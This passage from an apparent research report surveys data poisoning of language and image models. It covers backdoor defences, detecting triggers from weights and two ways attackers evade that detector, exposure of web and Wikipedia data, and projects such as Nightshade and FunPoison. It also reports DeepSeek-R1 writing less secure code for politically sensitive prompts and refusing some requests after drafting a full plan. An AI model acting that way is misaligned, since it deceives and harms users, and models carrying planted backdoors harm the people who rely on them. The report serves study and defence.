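A subject with few documents gets a weaker guarantee. If a collection has 200 documents about an obscure tax rule, each of 100 models sees about two of them. Many of the models will guess, and the vote might be 30 to 25, which guarantees the answer against only two poisoned documents. Replacing partition voting with a better method may not help much, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if the paper's unproved conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

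Splitting the data has serious drawbacks for language models. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 260 billion tokens, so each of 100 models would get 2.6 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 130 million weights, a hundredth the size of the one they trained on the full set. The developer would also have to run all 100 models to answer each question.

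Voting is also awkward when the output is text, because 100 correct answers to a tax question could use 100 different wordings. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes the original method as poorly suited to generating text and offers a version that calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. Training only part of each model makes this version faster but weakens the guarantee. It could help when the developer fears one specific output, such as an instruction to transfer money, but would be less useful for tax law, where an answer can be wrong in many ways.

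### Planting harmless triggers

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested a defence in which the developer plants backdoors and then removes them, similar to one that Bouger and colleagues suggest. During fine-tuning, the developer adds four made-up triggers, each to 1% of the examples, and pairs each trigger with a string of random words. The model then tends to process the developer's triggers and the attacker's trigger in partly the same way. In a second stage, the developer trains the model to answer 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, normally even when they contain the made-up triggers. This also weakens the attacker's trigger, without the developer having to identify it.

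Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the fine-tuning examples so that triggers made the model insult the user or refuse to answer. On models with 7 and 8 billion weights, the triggers worked on 36% to 96% of test instructions before a defence that used 128 clean examples, and on less than 4% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean examples often barely weakened the attack.

The defence also reduced the models' performance in some tests. A clean Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of instructions properly, while the defended versions answered between 76.6% and 88.9%. Much of that gap already existed in the poisoned models.

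Attack success also depended on the number of made-up triggers. With one, a smaller Qwen model still followed an attacker's trigger based on sentence structure 99% of the time. With two or four, attack success was below 2% for all four kinds of trigger. With six, it rose to between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many examples taught the model to respond strangely to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could not easily tell whether they had used the right number of made-up ones.

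The refusal test most resembles targeted degradation, because the model stops doing tasks it can normally do. But the defence teaches the model to ignore odd features of a prompt, so it offers no obvious help when a model fails on a particular subject. Backdoor unlearning has the same limitation.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a developer can examine the finished model. Most methods for finding a trigger run the model on many inputs and look for one that changes its behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed that an auditor can sometimes find part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

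The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model it came from, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that original. The method first subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's. It then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference would affect the early layers' processing of that token. A token that the suspect model has learned to treat as a trigger should have an unusually high score.

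The raw scores are misleading, because every fine-tuned version of a model tends to change in similar ways. Scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual range in clean models:

adjusted score = (score in suspect model − average score in clean models) ÷ standard deviation in clean models

The procedure reports the token with the highest adjusted score in any of the layers it examines. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tried it on 14 new backdoored models from two families. The models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a trigger appeared, in which case they agreed with a wrong answer suggested by the user. In all 14, the top token was part of the real trigger. For one family, the procedure had to pick it out of 49,152 tokens.

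Attackers who know about the method can defeat it. One attacker left the first 13 layers untouched during the poisoned training and then filled them with harmless changes. The method failed on all 16 of these models. Another attacker added a training penalty that discouraged high scores for the trigger. This hid the trigger from the method in both designs and at every penalty strength tested, and the backdoor still worked every time.

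Both of these attacks are model poisoning, so the 14 ordinary backdoors better indicate how well the method would work against someone who can only contribute text. But the models with those backdoors had at most about 360 million weights and learned one artificial task from data in which 12.5% of the examples contained the trigger. None of Khilar's tests used a model above 500 million weights. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that was almost perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5, on models with 7 billion.

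The method can also detect whether a model has a backdoor. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developer had used a lower learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that test.

### When the subject is the condition

An auditor running a trigger search looks for text that makes the model misbehave when added to a prompt. If the model fails at tax law in general, every ordinary tax question already causes the failure, so there is no secret phrase to find. Adding the word "tax" to a chemistry question may do nothing, because the failure depends on the question's subject.

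Inspecting the weights would probably have a similar problem, although Khilar did not test it. Questions about tax can use words such as "income", "deduction" and "estate", so the effect might be spread over many tokens, each with only a slightly raised score. Legitimate fine-tuning on tax documents could raise the same scores. If "deduction" ranked first, the auditor would have a useful hint about which subject to test, but no evidence of an attack.

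Subject-by-subject tests and answer checks like the one by Alber and colleagues avoid this problem because they look for wrong answers instead of a trigger.

### Provenance records and the legal duty

Because filters can miss poison, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) recommends checking the provenance of training data for high-stakes uses and doing more work on auditing models. A provenance record shows where a document came from, when the developer collected it and how it was handled afterwards. If the record includes a digital fingerprint of the file, the developer can also check whether the file has changed since.

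Records of where training documents came from cannot show whether the documents are true. They may also make poisoned data look trustworthy, because a false comment on a respected website would be listed under the website's name. The records are most useful once someone has found a problem. A developer who traces a wrong tax answer to one document can look up everything else from the same source, remove it and work out which models trained on it.

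Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't prescribe a method or set a maximum error rate for individual subjects.

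The duty depends on what a system is for. A chatbot that answers taxpayers' general questions would probably not count as high-risk, while a system that helps judges research and interpret tax law generally would.

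## Evidence from deployed models and deliberate poisoning campaigns

Researchers have found a deployed model that fails selectively, and they have found propaganda in text that developers train on. However, none of the incidents and campaigns described below is a confirmed case of data planted by outsiders making a deployed language model worse at one subject.

Usually only the developer can run the retraining test that would confirm that poisoned data degraded a deployed model's capabilities, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded.

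### How exposed web data is

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could get altered material into widely used training datasets. Ten of the datasets they studied list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images, so someone who later gains control of an address can change what the next developer downloads. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two very large datasets would have cost about $60.

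Six of the ten collections now publish a digital fingerprint of each picture for developers to check. The check is effective, but enforcing it can discard more than half of a collection's remaining pictures. Of 2.9 million pictures from one older collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, largely because websites resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons.

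Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots, which can capture a bad edit before volunteers reverse it. Using 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in time for a snapshot. Their estimates for 35 other languages ran as high as 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing, which would probably stop anyone who tried to alter so many articles. Those limits would be less of an obstacle to an attacker targeting only tax law, who would have far fewer articles to change.

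It is unclear whether this weakness remains. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged it before the paper was published. Carlini and colleagues had proposed taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while editors reviewed recent changes. They estimated that lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

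The Wikimedia Foundation introduced a new set of exports and stopped producing mid-month snapshots in January 2026, according to its notice *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The notice doesn't mention poisoning, and one of the older exports of Wikipedia articles continues. Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but reducing their number is neither of the proposed fixes. The 6.5% estimate describes the system as it worked in 2022, and measuring how exposed the current one is would require a new study.

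Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already exploited the image datasets. They searched two of them for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one, and its new owner was only serving advertisements. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented selective failure in a deployed model concerns DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that, in tests, the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

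CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the instructions. Some versions named a type of client, such as a bank. Others added a political or geographic detail, such as a location in Tibet or a connection to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. None of these details affected what the code had to do. The company ran every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model rated the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in 85 answers that a person had also rated.

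When the prompt included no added detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the instructions specified that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 43%.

The gap in this one comparison could be due to chance. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and if the answers are independent, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, three or four gaps of that size could appear by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing. The details that made the code significantly less secure included Tibet, the Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and such closely related subjects would be unlikely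 to appear together by chance.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from its weights. They are a clear example of suppression, since the model's written reasoning in these cases often contained a detailed plan and pieces of code, followed by a one-line apology.

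CrowdStrike does not claim to know why the code was less secure, but suggests it may be a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". That training may have taught the model to associate some names with bad qualities, which could then have affected unrelated work such as programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code for certain groups.

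The tests do not show poisoning, because nobody has identified planted documents or an outsider who supplied them. If CrowdStrike's suggestion is right, the developer's own training caused the effect. The tests also had no clean control. CrowdStrike compared the same model with and without certain phrases, which shows that the phrases matter but not what in the training data made them matter. Ordinary sensitivity to wording may account for part of the effect, as with other unexplained failures.

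The case still shows that a capable model can have a selective weakness that general programming tests would miss. CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after R1's release. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed a similar pattern, often more strongly, so this kind of weakness may pass from one model to another.

### The Pravda network and live web search

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls the practice "LLM grooming". The group's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with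 propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes making chatbots repeat propaganda as a potential intent, so the motive is an inference.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. The company tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Many accounts treat this result as evidence of poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) is one of them, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot looks up while answering.

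A chatbot with web search can repeat a false article that was not in its training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for pretraining, so despite the paper's title, the chatbots probably found the article through live search. A chatbot's operator can stop this kind of influence by blocking the website, without changing the model.

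*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked falsehoods. The researchers asked the questions repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland on one day in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

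Nearly all the Pravda links appeared in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were filling gaps in search results, not showing the effects of manipulated training. This explains the links well but doesn't rule out an effect through training. Peng and colleagues found that obscure facts are the easiest to corrupt in a model's weights, so successful poisoning could produce the same concentration in narrow questions. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from training data, other websites or hallucination, and the study was not designed to distinguish between these.

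### Propaganda in the training text

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training more directly. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for material from several influence operations, then gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of known articles to see whether the model would reproduce the rest. It used the version without chatbot training, because that training can hide what a model has memorised.

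| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, because most of it is newer than the model's data |
| An article on "biolabs" in Ukraine by RT, a Russian state outlet | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A news site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
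| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its Iraq War documentary | Readable, like other press releases on Glassbridge sites | Yes, almost word for word |

DFRLab's evidence supports the claim that at least two pieces of state media material, the RT article and the CGTN press release, entered one model's training data and that the model memorised them. This is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that the training data of language models "has already been compromised". The model reproduced nothing from the Doppelgänger site, which suggests that material in the archive does not always affect a model, perhaps because developers filter and deduplicate what they download. A model that has memorised an article also won't necessarily present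 its claims as true. It may be able to complete the biolabs article and still tell a user that the article's claims are false.

None of this shows that a model lost an ability. The material could at most teach a model false claims about particular events, and DFRLab did not test whether the model's answers about Ukraine were worse than those of a model trained without the material.

Each monthly crawl covers about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 Pravda articles would make up 0.002% of one crawl even if they had all appeared in it. But they could make up most of the training text about a minor claim that no other outlet has covered. Pravda material may also enter training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources.

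DFRLab also states that a full retrain is the only remedy once such content is in a model's weights. The recovery experiments suggest otherwise for some planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues, for example, found that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference from their larger models.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that opponents of the AI industry launched in January 2026, openly aims to sabotage companies' models by getting their web crawlers to collect poisoned training data. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the project's members say they work for major US AI companies.

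According to Futurism, the project could in theory do serious damage if it reached a large enough scale. No one has measured its effect on any model. Broad damage would probably be difficult to cause, because availability attacks on classifiers needed a lot of poison and Jiang's scattered wrong answers did little harm to a model's mathematics.

The project also differs from targeted degradation in its stated aim, which is to make models malfunction in general. A developer would probably notice this in ordinary tests before release. If the project's members do work inside AI companies, they might have access that outsiders lack, but their employment wouldn't show whether any poisoned data has reached a finished model.

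### Nightshade and picture generators

In a less sweeping form of protest, people alter their own work so that it damages models trained on it without permission. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed the best-known tool, Nightshade, to make picture generators fail at chosen concepts. It changes pictures slightly, so that a picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person but has features that a generator associates with a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when a user asks for dogs.

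Shan and colleagues tested targeted degradation without a trigger on image generators rather than language models. They trained one generator from scratch on a million images and updated three others with 100,000 new ones. About 100 poisoned images were enough for a successful attack on any of the four. With 50, the generators drew the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time.

The damage spread to related concepts but not to distant ones. The table shows how often a poisoned version of Stable Diffusion XL, a popular open image generator, failed to draw the requested concept.

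| Concept requested | Average number of such concepts | Failures with 100 poisoned pictures | Failures with 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Nearest in meaning, such as synonyms | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| Close in meaning | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| Loosely related | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Distant | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean generators fail up to 8% of the time on this measure, so the attack had no detectable effect on distant concepts. But the measure only covers whether a picture shows the right thing, so it would not detect a general decline in quality.

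Nightshade also provides some direct evidence, missing from the pretraining experiments on text, that poison competes mainly with clean material on the same subject. In the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures on related concepts, and averaged 2% of that number. The ratio may differ for text, because a writer cannot hide a false statement about tax in a true-sounding sentence the way Nightshade hides a cat in a picture of a dog.

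Image generators seem to be especially vulnerable to poisoning when they are updated. The three generators that Shan and colleagues updated had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures, yet about 100 poisoned ones overrode that knowledge. The update probably contained only about 160 clean pictures related to a typical target, if it resembled the original data. After training on 200,000 more clean pictures chosen at random, a generator poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time, perhaps because few of the added pictures related to the target.

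Attacking many concepts at once can damage an image generator as a whole. With 250 concepts under attack, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures matched their prompts only slightly better than random noise would. But this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, 100 for each concept. If the clean data was still 100,000 pictures, poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the training set, about the share that earlier availability attacks needed.

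The researchers released Nightshade as a standalone app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. The downloads show demand for the tool, but they are not evidence that a commercial generator has become worse.

### FunPoison and programming models

*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to code. Its method, FunPoison, inserts short fragments that run without changing what a program does, so people can still use the code normally. In one experiment, the researchers altered 10% of the functions in a large public library, and it still passed all 57,764 of its tests.

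They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small programming model, on 100,000 functions in the language Java and tested it on 164 programming tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Tasks solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Clean code | 38% |
| 10% of functions poisoned | 20% |
| 10% of functions with the same fragments, placed where they never run | 38% |

The poisoned model solved 18 percentage points fewer tasks than the clean control and 11 fewer than the model before fine-tuning. The last row shows that the fragments did harm only when they were part of the code that runs. Xiao and colleagues think the model learned to reproduce them in its programs, where they interfered with the code meant to solve the task. Two models with 7 billion weights each lost 8 points relative to clean fine-tuning.

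Few experiments on language models come this close to demonstrating lost competence. The failure needs no trigger, affects a useful skill and is measured against a clean control. The model may still have learned a bad habit rather than lost knowledge, since the researchers did not test whether a little clean training would restore the skill. They also measured only code generation, so the experiment cannot show whether the damage extended beyond programming.

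The owner of a code collection can easily poison 10% of it, and anyone who copies the collection gets that share. An outsider with a few projects on a public website can't poison that much of a training set drawn from millions of programmers. FunPoison is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning on a single copied collection than about pretraining on the open web.

### The case for these tools and the harm to others

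Shan and colleagues argue that artists and publishers have little other protection. A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away, but companies are free to ignore the request, and the owner cannot reliably tell whether they did. Poisoned pictures make unauthorised training risky, which gives developers a reason to pay for a licence. Even a filter that caught every poisoned picture would serve the owner's purpose, because it would keep the work out of the training data.

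The main objection is that poisoning also harms people who copied nothing. A programmer who uses a poisoned coding assistant gets worse code and has no say in where its training data came from. Poisoning can also affect other artists. When Shan and colleagues poisoned the concept "fantasy art", the generator also failed on requests for the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter they had not targeted. Smaller developers may be harmed more than larger ones because, according to DFRLab, they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it carefully.

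Xiao and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn that FunPoison could disrupt legitimate training and advise against using it by default in collaborative open-source projects. They recommend that owners state openly that a collection contains poison and give authorised users a clean copy. A clear notice would protect developers who read it, but it would give less protection to those who later receive a copy of the code without the notice.
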